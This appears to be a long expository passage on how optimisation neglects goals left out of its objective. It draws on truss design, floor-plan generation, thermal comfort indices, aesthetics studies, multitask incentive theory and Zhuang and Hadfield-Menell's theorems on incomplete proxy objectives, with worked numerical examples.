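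This division of labour works when the faults are easy to repair. An engineer who finds that the 4 mm² leg buckles can make it thicker. The two-bar truss is harder to repair, because verification would reject it but no change in thickness would make it safe. It needs a third bar, and the search had already fixed the number of bars. If the engineer adds one by hand, the result may be safe, but the optimiser has not helped to find the best place for it.

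The other reply is that the missing properties can be added as constraints. *Topology Optimization of Truss Structures Considering Stress and Stability Constraints* (2019) attributes thin members that cannot resist buckling, and bars hinged end to end with nothing to hold them in place, to oversimplified problem formulations. Adding limits on stress and on local and overall buckling gave more realistic designs for simple trusses. The constrained problems are difficult to solve, and the method had not yet been scaled up to large designs.

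*Topology optimization of shipboard components for Navy shock certification* (2026) minimises the volume of a frame while limiting its calculated stress under naval shock. It also requires the frame's lowest natural frequency to be at least 25 Hz. No shock standard requires this minimum, which is there to stop the optimiser from producing a design in disconnected pieces. The final frame was right at the 25 Hz limit, so the constraint helped to determine its shape. The software combines the stresses throughout the frame into a single number that can fall below the true peak, so a frame can satisfy the stress limit even if some point in it exceeds the permitted stress.

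Another form of protection needs less computation because it uses information that the software already has. *Sensitivity Hot Spot Penalization* (2026) develops a method, recently introduced by Sigmund, that penalises sharp peaks in the sensitivities. A peak marks a spot where losing a little material would do a lot of harm, so the penalty favours designs that spread the load. The paper extends the method to several load cases and large three-dimensional structures. But the method is based on small changes, so it can miss parts that matter only after a larger failure. The middle bar of the intact truss has zero sensitivity, although it keeps the truss standing after a diagonal fails.

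Whiteside and colleagues acknowledge that fail-safe optimisation has advanced considerably, but their 2025 review is mostly about what its models still omit. For example, they found that no topology-based method for fail-safe design had yet included buckling, although experiments on trusses show that buckling bars play a critical part in collapses.

Suppose the bars of the three-bar truss are solid and round with pinned ends. By Euler's formula, a diagonal of 5.22 mm² buckles at about 900 newtons, which is more than the 707 newtons it carries in the intact truss. If the diagonal in tension breaks, the one in compression has to carry 1,414 newtons and buckles. In the strength-based version, the compression diagonal also buckles, at about 1,050 newtons. The standard design had thicker diagonals that could take about 1,650 newtons, so spreading the material over three bars also reduced the undamaged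 truss's margin against buckling. Hollow bars could restore that margin, but neither calculation would give the engineer a reason to use them.

The review's broadest criticism is that the optimisation methods it covers rely on static analysis, which covers only the forces in a structure after it has come to rest, whereas guidelines for collapse-resistant design recommend dynamic analysis. For example, if two identical springs share a weight equally and one snaps, a static calculation puts the full weight on the other. In reality the weight drops, overshoots its new resting position and briefly stretches the remaining spring with a force of 1.5 times the weight. A spring that breaks at 1.2 times the weight would therefore pass the static test but fail in use. Engineers can multiply the static loads by a safety factor to allow for this, but according to the review the standard factors are inconsistent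 and generally too cautious.

Most of the methods also assume that the material is elastic, meaning that it springs back when the load is removed. Steel stretched beyond its elastic limit usually deforms permanently before it breaks, which can let it pass load to neighbouring parts. In *Fail-safe optimization concerning partial damage*, Whiteside, Fairclough and Rigby (2026) examined a three-bar problem in which a badly damaged bar can require a heavier structure than a missing one. A bar that has lost 99% of its cross-section still has to stretch with the rest of the structure, so an elastic calculation finds it overstressed and adds material to limit the movement. If the bar is removed entirely, that extra material is no longer needed. When they allowed the steel to deform permanently, this sudden change in required material disappeared, and for nearly severed bars the structure needed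 up to 80% less material.

Other omissions in the review concern what counts as success. Nearly all the deterministic methods, which treat the damage as certain, forbid any further failure after the first. Building designers mainly want to prevent *disproportionate* collapse, in which a small amount of damage brings down a much larger part of the structure. They may accept losing one section if the rest stands, and can plan for this by dividing the structure into compartments or including parts meant to break first. Whiteside and colleagues suggest that forbidding all further failure could waste material. They also note that few methods account for the bending strength of joints, which often helps real trusses stay up, or for how hard the complicated designs are to build.

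The newest evidence suggests that part of the gap may be easier to close than the review implies. In *Truss fail-safe optimization*, Whiteside, Dennis and colleagues (2026) compared three static and two dynamic analyses on a four-bar truss, searching a grid of possible designs to map how the results varied. When the steel could stretch to eight times its yield strain, permanent deformation absorbed much of the energy of the sudden loss. The best design under the full dynamic analysis then came within 2% of the minimum from a simple static calculation that treats the steel as perfectly plastic. They recommend developing that calculation further because it captures most of the effect with far less computation. For materials that can't stretch this much, they recommend a dynamic elastic analysis, which gives a heavier and more conservative design.

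## Comfort, appearance and everyday use

The pleasantness of a room, unlike the strength of a damaged truss, depends on the people in it, and design software usually has no equation for it. In *Evolving Floorplans*, the designer and programmer Joel Simon tried planning a whole building from a few measurable goals.

### A school with short walks

Simon started from the floor plan of an elementary school in Maine. The Architect's Newspaper describes the usual school as a long corridor with classrooms off the sides. Simon gave his program a list of rooms and the expected flow of people between them, and used it to search for a better layout.

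The program is a *genetic algorithm*, which scores a population of candidate designs, then makes new ones by combining and randomly changing the best. It stores each floor plan as a network in which each room is a node with a given size and weighted links connect the nodes. Links between rooms that must be next to each other, such as the kitchen and the cafeteria, get the highest weight. To turn a network into a plan, the program arranges the nodes, lets a simulation of physical forces settle them into position, and draws walls around the room centres. It then finds routes for the hallways with a method modelled on ants, in which simulated walkers explore partly at random and mark good paths for others to follow.

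One run minimised traffic between classes and material use. Another also minimised the length of fire escape routes. Simon then tried adding windows to the score, giving classrooms priority over storage rooms, and the program produced plans with many interior courtyards. He called the results "biological in appearance, intriguing in character and wildly irrational in practice".

A rough calculation shows why windows had to be scored separately. Suppose a school has 36 classrooms, each 8 m square, with corridors of negligible width. In two rows of 18, every room has an outside wall, but someone walking parallel to the walls has to cover 144 m between the centres of the two rooms furthest apart. Six rows of six cut this to 80 m but leave the 16 inner rooms without an outside wall. Courtyards would give those rooms windows, but they add outside wall, which takes more material and loses heat.

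Simon's goals also did not include noise, temperature, construction cost, whether desks fit into a many-sided room, whether a teacher can see along a winding hallway, or whether a new pupil can find the way. Simon suggested adding the terrain, the path of the sun, existing trees and limits on the building's outline.

Simon left out convention and ease of construction so that he could approach floor plans purely as an optimisation problem. His plans are therefore poor evidence of what an architect would build with the same software, but they show how far a layout can drift from normal buildings when nothing in the score prevents it. He had mixed feelings about the project, and wrote that ignoring the rules of architecture made the results very hard to evaluate.

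He gives no figures for the walking or material that his school plans saved. *Self-Organising Floor Plans in Care Homes* (Carta, St. Loe and colleagues, 2020), which Simon co-authored, applies the same algorithm to a care home in Winnipeg and reports measured gains. The team specified two units, each with twelve bedrooms, a kitchen, a dining room, a living area and an activity area, and minimised the distances within and between the units. They then simulated residents who walked from their rooms and were drawn to communal areas that came into view.

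| Simulated result | Original plan | Optimised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Number of journeys | 88,255 | 99,528 |
| Total distance | 6,465 km | 3,717 km |
| Average journey | 73.25 m | 37.34 m |

The average journey length fell by almost half. The total distance fell by less, about 43%, because the simulated residents made more journeys in the new plan, though Carta and colleagues describe the total as halved. The comparison between the plans is more trustworthy than the distances themselves, because they assume that an average journey takes three minutes and consider 73 m in line with a normal walking speed of 84 m a minute. At that speed, a person would cover about 250 m in three minutes.

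The new plan shortened walks, but it also spread out the bedrooms, which nobody had asked for. Architects usually group the bedrooms in a care home to keep them quiet and to stop passing residents from intruding. Carta and colleagues suggest setting the doors back from the corridors and soundproofing the walls. They also list criteria for future versions, including ambience, thermal comfort, light, acoustics, glare and ease of finding the way. Ease of finding the way could matter a great deal, because research they cite links simple layouts with better orientation among people with dementia. A resident might have half as far to walk and still get lost more often, which the simulation could not show because its walkers did not have dementia.

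### Turning comfort into a number

Engineers have had a measure of thermal comfort since about 1970, so these buildings did not need a new one. The Danish engineer Ole Fanger developed it from experiments in climate chambers with 1,396 people, most of college age. His index, the *predicted mean vote* (PMV), estimates the average answer a group of people would give on a scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). It has six inputs: air temperature, the temperature of the surrounding surfaces, air speed, humidity, clothing and physical activity.

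The calculation starts with the body's heat balance. Let *M* be the heat that the body produces, and let *L* be the surplus left after subtracting the heat it would lose in that room if its skin temperature and sweating were at comfortable levels. For people doing ordinary indoor work, both are in watts per square metre of body surface, and

PMV = (0.303*e*^(−0.036*M*) + 0.028) × *L*

Someone at a desk produces about 70 W/m², which makes the bracketed term about 0.052. A surplus of 10 W/m² therefore gives a PMV of about 0.5, halfway between neutral and slightly warm.

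Fanger counted people as dissatisfied if they voted 2 or more points away from neutral. A second formula estimates their share, the *predicted percentage of dissatisfied* (PPD):

PPD = 100 − 95*e*^(−0.03353 PMV⁴ − 0.2179 PMV²)

This formula predicts that 5% of people will be dissatisfied at a PMV of 0, the best possible score, 10% at 0.5, 26% at 1 and 77% at 2. With these two formulas, a program could score thousands of rooms without asking anybody how they feel.

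Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV*, compared the index with what people reported in real buildings. They used 56,771 records that had both a vote and a PMV, from a global database of field studies compiled for ASHRAE, an American society of heating and cooling engineers. When both were rounded to the scale's seven points, the index matched the person's vote 34% of the time. On average it was wrong by about one point. It did best when it predicted "neutral", which was right 43% of the time. Its predictions of "cold" were right only 7% of the time, half the success rate of a random guess.

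About 41% of the people in the sample felt neutral, so a forecaster who always answered "neutral" would have been right more often than the index. That forecast would be useless to a designer, because it would never identify a cold room.

The index predicts the average vote of a group, and individuals in the same room are bound to differ, so Cheung and colleagues also compared averages. When the PMV rose by one point, the average vote rose by only 0.41. In rooms that the index rated as cold, people on average felt no colder than slightly cool. An engineer who relies on the index may waste energy by heating or cooling a building more than its occupants need.

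The PMV's accuracy was 34% in offices and classrooms but 25% in homes, possibly because people at home have more ways to adapt, such as changing clothes or opening a window. The PPD formula did better. Where people said they felt neutral or only slightly warm or cool, it came close to the share who found the conditions unacceptable. Most of the error therefore came from predicting how warm people would feel. On the same database, a simple model that used only air temperature predicted this better than the PMV did.

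Some of the error may come from the inputs. Rupp, Kazanci and Toftum (2021), in *Investigating current trends in clothing insulation*, describe clothing as one of the hardest inputs to estimate in field studies. Li, Rezgui and colleagues (2020) tried to correct the index itself. In *Development of an adaptation table to enhance the accuracy*, they proposed a table of adjustments because the standards assume that one formula suits a large population.

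A furniture maker can lay a thin mat of pressure sensors on a chair and record how a sitter's weight spreads over it. The peaks in pressure are more useful than the average, because they can reveal an edge that digs into the thighs. But a pressure map does not record whether the seat gets hot, whether the sitter can change position or how hard it is to stand up. Software could estimate the pressures before anyone builds the chair, using a computer model of the body, but someone would have to choose whose body to model.

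### Scoring appearance

Psychologists have looked for rules behind people's taste in objects, and one of the oldest is *unity in variety*. According to this principle, people most like designs that balance variety (how much the parts differ) with unity (how much the parts seem to belong together).

Loos, van der Wolk and colleagues (2022), in *Towards intentional aesthetics within topology optimization by applying the principle of unity-in-variety*, tested this on computed structures. They suspected that these shapes already had plenty of variety and needed more unity. They generated chairs and beams with a topology optimisation app, chose six of each, and redrew them by hand to make the bars more uniform in thickness, balance the solid areas against the holes, or make lines continue smoothly through the joints. In an online survey, 37 people then saw each original next to its edited version.

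On average, the participants preferred the edited shape in 11 of the 12 pairs. The preference was stronger for chairs (1.3 points on a scale from −3 to 3) than for beams (0.5). They also rated the edited version as more unified in all 11 of those pairs. The one pair in which they did not prefer the edited shape was a beam whose edited version seemed slightly more unified but much more varied, perhaps because the added material made its bars less even.

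The result supports the idea that a more orderly shape looks better, but it is weaker evidence about the balance between unity and variety. In nine of the eleven pairs, the preferred shape had less variety as well as more unity, so a preference for plainer shapes would explain those results just as well. To find a balance, the experiment would have needed several versions of each design, including some with too little variety. Loos and colleagues also picked originals on which their edits would make a large difference, so we cannot infer from the 11 out of 12 how often a typical optimised shape could be improved.

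All the participants were students or recent graduates of Delft University of Technology, and 21 of the 37 already knew the principle from their design studies. On average, the other 16 had the same preferences in every pair, so design training is less likely to explain the result. Individual ratings varied widely. The survey covered comfort separately, but comments from ten participants suggested that they had judged a chair's beauty partly by how comfortable it seemed.

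People rated the unity and the researchers made the edits, so this work does not give an optimiser a formula for beauty. A program can still calculate some of the ingredients. For example, the standard deviation of the bar thicknesses, divided by their average, is 0 for four bars that are all 4 mm thick and about 0.4 for bars of 2, 3, 5 and 6 mm. This measure would capture one of the edits that Loos and colleagues made, but a dull grid of identical bars would also score perfectly. Loos and colleagues note that researchers have used uniform thickness in topology optimisation, often for strength or ease of production, but have paid less attention to whether lines continue across joints.

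Other parts of taste depend on more than the outline. Berghman and Hekkert, in *The beauty of balance*, put unity in variety alongside two more principles. People like products that are as new as possible while still acceptable, and products that make them feel independent while still connected to others. What seems new or acceptable depends on what a buyer has seen before, so the same chair could score differently in ten years.

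A designer can also supply an example of the desired appearance instead of defining beauty. *Structure and appearance optimization for controllable shape design* describes software that optimises a shape for its structural properties and its resemblance to a pattern the user chooses. Resemblance doesn't measure beauty, so a person still has to choose an attractive pattern.

### What designers do with goals they cannot enter

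Most commercial tools have no input for appearance, so users work around the omission. For *Generative Design*, Saadi and Yang (2023) interviewed two industrial designers, two mechanical engineers and two architectural designers about products ranging from small brackets to large buildings. One of them said that appearance mattered "non-officially", but that bosses, experts and clients expected a shape that simply met the constraints. Nothing in that project's stated objectives indicated that appearance mattered.

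All six described ways to influence appearance. They adjusted the loads, added regions that had to stay empty, or gave the software a starting shape. One cut a computed part in half, mirrored it to make it symmetrical, and used the result as the starting shape for another run. Another tried 37 versions of the inputs before being satisfied.

Designers also overruled the score when they chose between results. One rejected a part because it looked badly machined, although it would have saved a lot of weight. Another found that the best-performing shape for one location was very hard to build, and people who saw it said it looked so narrow that they would be scared to use it. Such fear may be unfounded if the calculation is right, but it can still keep people from using the structure.

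These workarounds can make the calculation misleading. Suppose an armrest has to carry 100 newtons and the designer enters 60 because the smaller load gives a slimmer shape. The software will then check only that the armrest can carry 60 newtons. An engineer who analyses the final shape with the real load would catch the problem. Saadi and Yang say it is unclear how the workarounds affect performance, and they recommend controlled laboratory experiments on how the tools change designers' work.

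The six interviewees were recruited through the researchers' contacts and referrals, so their accounts cannot show how common any of this is. The accounts are consistent with the story of Starck's chair, in which the designer judged by eye much of what the objective did not measure. One interviewee also warned that designers who concentrate on the technical side of optimisation can easily lose sight of the community that will use the result. An experienced designer with time for 37 attempts can make up for such omissions, but one in a hurry may accept the first result that passes.

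### Three meanings of "qualitative"

People who call comfort or beauty qualitative may mean that nobody has measured it, that the available measure is poor, or that no single scale would suit everyone. People often confuse these claims, although they call for different responses.

Simon did not measure temperature in his school plans. He could have added a thermal comfort index to the score, as he did with windows, and the plans might have changed considerably. Calling a requirement "qualitative" is a poor excuse for leaving it out when a usable measure exists.

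The index would not have resolved this, though, because it often mispredicts how warm people feel. This is a measurement problem that more data or a better formula should reduce. Until then, a designer can give the index little weight, or use it only to rule out rooms that are clearly too hot.

People would still disagree about comfort even if the instrument were perfect. If five of ten colleagues in an office vote −2 (cool) and five vote +2 (warm), their average vote is 0, so a predicted mean vote (PMV) of 0 would be exactly right. The PPD formula would predict that 5% are dissatisfied, but by Fanger's own definition all ten are. Turning up the heating would help the five who feel cool and make the other five less comfortable. Desk fans for the warm group and heaters for the cool group would help more than a better forecast of the average.

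These problems usually occur together in real data. In the study by Cheung and colleagues, the PMV accounted for only 8% of the variation in people's votes. The remaining 92% includes errors in the formula, badly estimated clothing and real differences between people in identical conditions. The figure does not separate these, so we cannot use it to estimate how accurate a better index could become.

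Designers can allow for differences between people without scoring them, as in the care home. Carta and colleagues explain that people with dementia need the right amount of social and sensory stimulation, which varies between people and over time. Their design criteria therefore included several lounges and activity spaces of different sizes in each unit, so that residents could choose for themselves. A program can easily check the number and size of rooms without data on what each resident prefers at a given time.

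People's preferences vary, but they overlap enough for a designer to take some of them into account. The students with and without design training agreed, on average, about every pair of shapes, and a seat edge that cuts into the thighs will bother nearly anyone. A designer can rule out what almost everybody dislikes and leave the remaining choices to the users.

### Are economical shapes beautiful anyway?

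This effort would be unnecessary if efficiency always brought good looks and comfort, as it sometimes does. Several museums of design and modern art have Laarman's Bone Chair in their permanent collections. Some designers want the organic look. One of Saadi and Yang's interviewees spent a long time adjusting the inputs so that a part would look as if generative design software had made it. Shorter walks can also make daily life more comfortable, at least for people who find walking difficult.

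Improving a design's appearance may help it meet some other requirements. The uniform bars that Loos and colleagues used to make shapes more attractive can also make them more robust and easier to produce.

But famous examples are a biased sample, because museums tend to collect attractive designs. Loos and colleagues call the attractiveness of optimised shapes "largely coincidental" and note that it varies greatly from one design to another. In their survey, people preferred the redrawn version of a structure to the original in all but one pair. Even if the originals were attractive, a similar shape was usually more so. Loos and colleagues expected their edits to weaken the structures but did not measure how much stiffness was lost.

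The examples therefore show that efficiency and beauty aren't always opposed, but not that making a structure more efficient will keep making it more beautiful or more comfortable. Removing unnecessary parts from a heavy chair may make it both lighter and better looking, but if the legs become too thin, people won't want to sit on it.

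## When a measured goal takes resources from unmeasured ones

An employer who pays for output has much the same problem as a designer who minimises weight. Workers have limited effort, so effort spent on the part of the job that earns a bonus is unavailable for the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when it is best to offer no bonus.

Supporters of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to cut back on activities that the tests missed, such as encouraging curiosity and improving pupils' speech and writing. Both predictions can come true, because a bonus can increase a teacher's total effort and also move some of it from untested activities to tested ones.

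### A worker with two tasks

In the simplest version of the model, a worker puts effort *t*₁ into a task that the employer can measure and *t*₂ into one that the employer can't. The effort costs the worker *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂) in tiredness and lost leisure, and brings the employer a benefit *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂). The employer observes only *x* = *t*₁ + ε, where ε is a random error with variance σ², and pays

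wage = β + α*x*

Here β is a fixed amount and α is the bonus rate. The worker chooses the efforts that maximise expected pay minus the cost of effort. At that choice, the cost per unit of extra effort equals the bonus rate α on the measured task and is zero on the unmeasured task, where extra effort earns nothing.

The worker may still put some effort into the unmeasured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work without extra pay because they may enjoy it up to a point. A bonus for the measured task can reduce this voluntary effort on the unmeasured one.

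The best bonus rate maximises the combined gain of employer and worker, which is *B* − *C* − ½*r*α²σ². The last term is the cost of making pay depend on luck, and *r* measures how much the worker dislikes risk. If the worker puts some effort into both tasks, the best rate is

α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

The subscripts stand for derivatives. *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. *C*₁₂ is positive if work on one task makes work on the other more costly. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. The numerator is therefore the benefit of an extra unit of measured effort minus the benefit of the unmeasured effort it displaces. The denominator reduces the bonus when the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, but only the numerator can make the best bonus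 zero or negative.

Suppose the measure is exact, each unit of measured effort is worth 1 to the employer, and each extra unit takes half a unit of effort from the unmeasured task. If unmeasured effort is also worth 1 per unit, the best bonus rate is 1 − (0.5 × 1) = 0.5. The best rate falls to zero if unmeasured effort is worth 2 per unit, and to −0.5 if it is worth 3, which means the employer would like to penalise output. But a worker who loses nothing by holding back output could avoid the penalty, so the best available rate is again zero.

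The sign of *C*₁₂ matters as much as its size, because an unmeasured task is a reason to weaken a bonus only if it competes with the measured one. If practice in basic skills made it easier to teach higher-level thinking, each extra unit of effort on basic skills might bring half a unit of effort on higher-level thinking. With both worth 1 per unit, the best bonus rate would then be 1.5, more than the measured effort is worth by itself.

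### When a fixed wage is best

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a stronger result for a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The proof assumes that the builder's cost depends only on the total effort put into punctuality (*t*₁) and care (*t*₂), and that the builder will willingly supply some effort for a fixed fee. It also assumes that a job done without care is worthless to the homeowner, however promptly it is finished, so *B*(*t*₁, 0) = 0.

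Under these assumptions, any bonus for punctuality ruins the job. An hour spent on speed is no more tiring than an hour spent on care, but it earns more, so the builder puts every hour into speed. A penalty for punctuality would shift all the builder's effort to care and reduce the total effort. With a fixed fee, the builder has no financial reason to favour either and will divide the time as the homeowner asks. The fixed fee is therefore best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

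A fixed fee would fail if the builder did nothing without a bonus. If care were useful but not essential, a quick and careless job might still be worth paying for. Most real jobs probably fall between these cases, and for them a weaker bonus is better than a strong one or none at all.

Holmstrom and Milgrom used the result to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward timely completion, even though delays are common. Commercial construction contracts often do reward it, which they attributed to commercial buyers being able to specify and check quality more easily. They also acknowledged that the difference could arise because homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would make a deadline hard to enforce.

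Fast-food chains offered very different incentives for running similar restaurants. At the time, franchisees of chains such as McDonald's and Burger King paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value, so the strong incentive to raise today's sales competes with a strong incentive to look after the business. A salaried manager with the same sales incentive would have much less reason to look after it. This pattern fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment because franchisees and managers differ in other ways.

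### A bonus in five Chinese factories

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports such an experiment with 126 workers in five factories in Fujian, in south-eastern China. The workers packed or finished clocks, alarms and accessories for GPS devices, or did simple work on clock parts. Managers recorded each worker's output but checked at most 5% of the products for quality, and they did not record who had made the faulty ones.

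The researchers secretly hired inspectors to check everything and trace each defect to a worker. Every worker went through an ordinary round, a bonus round and a control round, each typically lasting a day. In the bonus round, workers received extra pay for each unit above an hourly target, set on average 24% above normal output. The bonuses came to roughly 40% of base pay. In the control round, workers received only a letter encouraging them to work hard. Half the workers had the bonus round first and half had the control round first.

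Hourly output was 16.2% higher with the bonus than in the control round, and the defect rate was 72.4% higher. The defect rate was the number of mistakes divided by the number the worker could have made, because a single task, such as packing an alarm, involved several steps that could each go wrong.

The evidence that quality fell is stronger than the evidence for how much it fell. The 72.4% comes from a statistical model of the logarithm of the defect rate. About a quarter of the hours had no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added a tiny amount to every rate. They report that the results do not depend on the amount added. The simple averages show a smaller difference. The defect rate was 1.2% in the control round and 1.6% in the bonus round, an increase of about a third. The p-value for this difference was 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.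 But the simple averages combine factories with very different products and defect rates, and the model accounts for these differences.

The effect also depended on how the factory normally paid its workers. Among those with a fixed hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29.0% and the defect rate by 97.0%. Those already on piece rates, who earned a set amount per unit, produced only 3.7% more, with no statistically significant change in defects. The journal version of the study (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) again reported a significant loss of quality only among workers on a fixed wage. The workers on piece rates may already have been producing nearly as much as they could. But the researchers did not assign the factories' usual pay schemes at random, so some other difference between the factories could have contributed.

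In the control round, the encouraging letter raised output by 9.4% above the ordinary round without a statistically significant rise in defects. The quality loss therefore seems to come at least partly from what the bonus rewarded, not just from faster production.

The loss of quality did not make the bonus a mistake. Suppose each unit can have only one defect. At the average rates, a worker who makes 100 units with 1.2 defects in the control round would make about 116 units with 1.9 defects with the bonus. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the factory loses only if a defect costs more than about 25 times what an extra unit is worth. If each unit has five possible defects, the figure falls to about five times. A scratched clock would probably not cost that much, but an alarm that fails during a burglary might. Hong and colleagues also found that output rose after subtracting defects.

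Earlier studies had mixed results, and many found little or no loss in the unrewarded part of the job. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is partly because employers in those studies could observe the unrewarded part. An earlier experiment in one of the same factories found that a bonus for quantity did not reduce quality on tasks where managers could see the quality of the work. In another case, car windscreen installers were paid piece rates but had to replace faulty windscreens at their own cost, which protected quality.

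### A limit that all the attributes share

Fixed wages can work because people do some careful work without a bonus, but an optimiser does no work on a requirement such as comfort unless its objective or constraints include it. A topology optimisation program needs an objective to determine where to move material, and it optimises that objective as far as the constraints and its stopping rule allow.

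In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that a system optimising an objective that depends on only some of the variables it controls "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables.

The word "often" is important. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, questions whether the remark is obviously true. It suggests that the remark probably holds when a system maximises or minimises something to an unusual degree, but might not if the variables need only reach plausible values. A program asked for any chair under 5 kg could stop at the first one it finds, even if it has padding, whereas a program asked for the lightest possible chair would remove the padding.

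Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, gave precise conditions under which an incomplete objective leads to extreme results. They describe the state of the world by a list of *L* numbers, *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*_L), one for each attribute that the user cares about. The true utility *U*(*s*) rises with each attribute. The optimiser receives a proxy *Ũ* that depends on only *J* < *L* of the attributes and rises with each of those. They assume that these attributes are measured without error.

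Two kinds of limit apply:

*C*(*s*) ≤ 0, and *s*ᵢ ≥ *b*ᵢ for every attribute *i*

The first represents a resource that all the attributes share, such as money, material or a user's attention. *C* rises with every attribute, so improving any of them uses some of the resource. The second stops each attribute from falling below a floor, *b*ᵢ. Both *U* and *C* are continuous, so they have no sudden jumps.

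The optimiser starts from an allowed state and changes it gradually, staying within the constraints. It eventually raises the proxy to its highest possible value, or as close as it can get. If the proxy has no upper bound, it grows indefinitely. The proofs do not depend on how the optimiser searches.

**Theorem 1.** If the state settles down to some final state *s**, every attribute *k* that the proxy omits ends at its floor:

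*s*ₖ* = *b*ₖ

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an omitted attribute ended above its floor. The optimiser could lower it slightly and use the shared resource this freed to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy's value, so the supposed final state had not maximised the proxy.

This matches the earlier invented example, in which the software moved all of the backrest's material to the seat once leaning back had no weight in the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that such a result need not be bad for the user, because the lowest possible level of the neglected attribute might be acceptable. Theorem 1 therefore predicts neglect, but not how much it will harm the user.

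### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 concerns the cost. It depends on the set of allowed states whose utility is at least some chosen level *u*:

{*s* : *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*}

This set ignores the floors. The condition requires it to be *compact* for every *u*. For the functions in this model, that means all the states in the set fit inside a box of finite size. Moving far enough from the present state in any direction therefore leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than *u*.

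**Theorem 2.** The condition holds for every *u* if and only if the following is true. Take any level of utility *u*, however low, any continuous proxy that rises with the attributes it includes but omits at least one, and any omitted attribute *k*. Then there is a number *B* such that

if *b*ₖ < *B*, then lim *U*(*s*⁽ᵗ⁾) ≤ *u* as *t* → ∞

where *s*⁽ᵗ⁾ is the state at time *t*. In words, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, complete optimisation of the proxy leaves the user at or below any level of misery that anyone cares to name. (This is the case in which the proxy steadily approaches its highest value. If it approaches that value only from time to time, the paper proves a similar result for the lowest levels that utility keeps returning to.)

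To see why, suppose the user wants utility to stay at *u* or above. Among the states that meet this requirement, one has the highest proxy value, because a continuous function reaches a maximum on a compact set. From that state, the optimiser can lower the omitted attribute a little and raise one in the proxy. The new state has a higher proxy value than any state that meets the requirement. An optimiser that keeps improving the proxy must eventually pass the highest proxy value among those states, and from then on utility is below *u*. The theorem needs a low floor because the optimiser must have room to lower the omitted attribute.

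The compactness condition rules out cases like the following. Let the true utility be *a* + *b*, let the limit be *a* + *b* ≤ 0, and let the objective reward only *a*. The optimiser can raise *a* to a million by lowering *b* to minus a million, and the utility is still zero. The allowed states with a utility of zero form an endless line, so they do not fit in any finite box. Giving up one unit of *b* always yields one unit of *a*, which the user values equally. An unbalanced result is harmful only if this exchange gets worse as it continues.

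Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the worsening exchange with a quantity they call *sensitivity*:

(∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ)

This sensitivity is the extra utility that a user gets from spending a little more of the shared resource on attribute *i*. They prove that the set is compact under three conditions. First, sensitivity must never rise as an attribute grows, and must tend to zero. Second, *U* and *C* must each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute. Third, the resource needed for each extra unit of any attribute must never fall below some positive amount. The first condition is a form of diminishing returns, which is common in practice. For example, a second armrest is worth less to a user than the first.

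### Two attributes and one limit

An invented example makes the theorem easier to follow. The true utility is *a* + *b*, the shared limit is

*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ ≤ 2

and the objective rewards only *a*. The two terms in the limit can be read as amounts of material, with two units available in total. Raising an attribute by 1 takes about 2.7 times as much material, and lowering it by 1 leaves about 37% of what it had. Zero is just a point on the scale, so a negative score does not mean that the attribute has disappeared.

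Neither attribute can exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, even with all the material. If the utility is at least *u*, neither can be lower than *u* − 0.69 either, because the other could not make up the difference. All such states therefore fit in a finite box, and Theorem 2 applies. (The sufficient conditions based on sensitivity would not have settled this, because the material needed for a small rise in *b* shrinks towards zero as *b* falls. They are enough to prove compactness, but a problem can be compact without meeting them.)

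Suppose that the optimiser starts at *a* = −1 and *b* = 0.49, with all the material in use, and moves it gradually from *b* to *a*:

| Stage | *a* | *b* | Material for *a* | Material for *b* | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1.00 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 1.63 | −0.51 |
| Best for the user | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Some loss | 0.33 | −0.50 | 1.39 | 0.61 | −0.17 |
| Back to the starting utility | 0.49 | −1.00 | 1.63 | 0.37 | −0.51 |
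| Well past it | 0.67 | −3.00 | 1.95 | 0.05 | −2.33 |
| Further still | 0.69 | −10.00 | almost 2 | almost 0 | −9.31 |

At first, the optimiser helps. The starting point gives *a* too little material, so moving some from *b* to *a* raises the true utility from −0.51 to 0. The measured score also rises, so a user who compared the two at this stage would have good reason to trust the score.

Past *a* = 0, the optimiser's score keeps rising while the user becomes worse off. Each small increase in *a* benefits the user less than the resulting fall in *b* harms them, but the score doesn't reflect this. By the time *b* reaches −1, the user has lost everything gained since the start. This is over-optimisation, and it happens even though the optimiser measures *a* perfectly and the user really wants *a*.

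The last improvements in the measured attribute, *a*, do by far the most harm for their size. As *b* falls from −3 to −10, the optimiser gains only 0.025 in *a*, while the user loses about 7 in utility. Because *b* has no lower limit, the optimiser can keep moving resources from *b* to *a*, so the user's loss has no limit even though *a* can never pass 0.69.

### When the theorem does not apply

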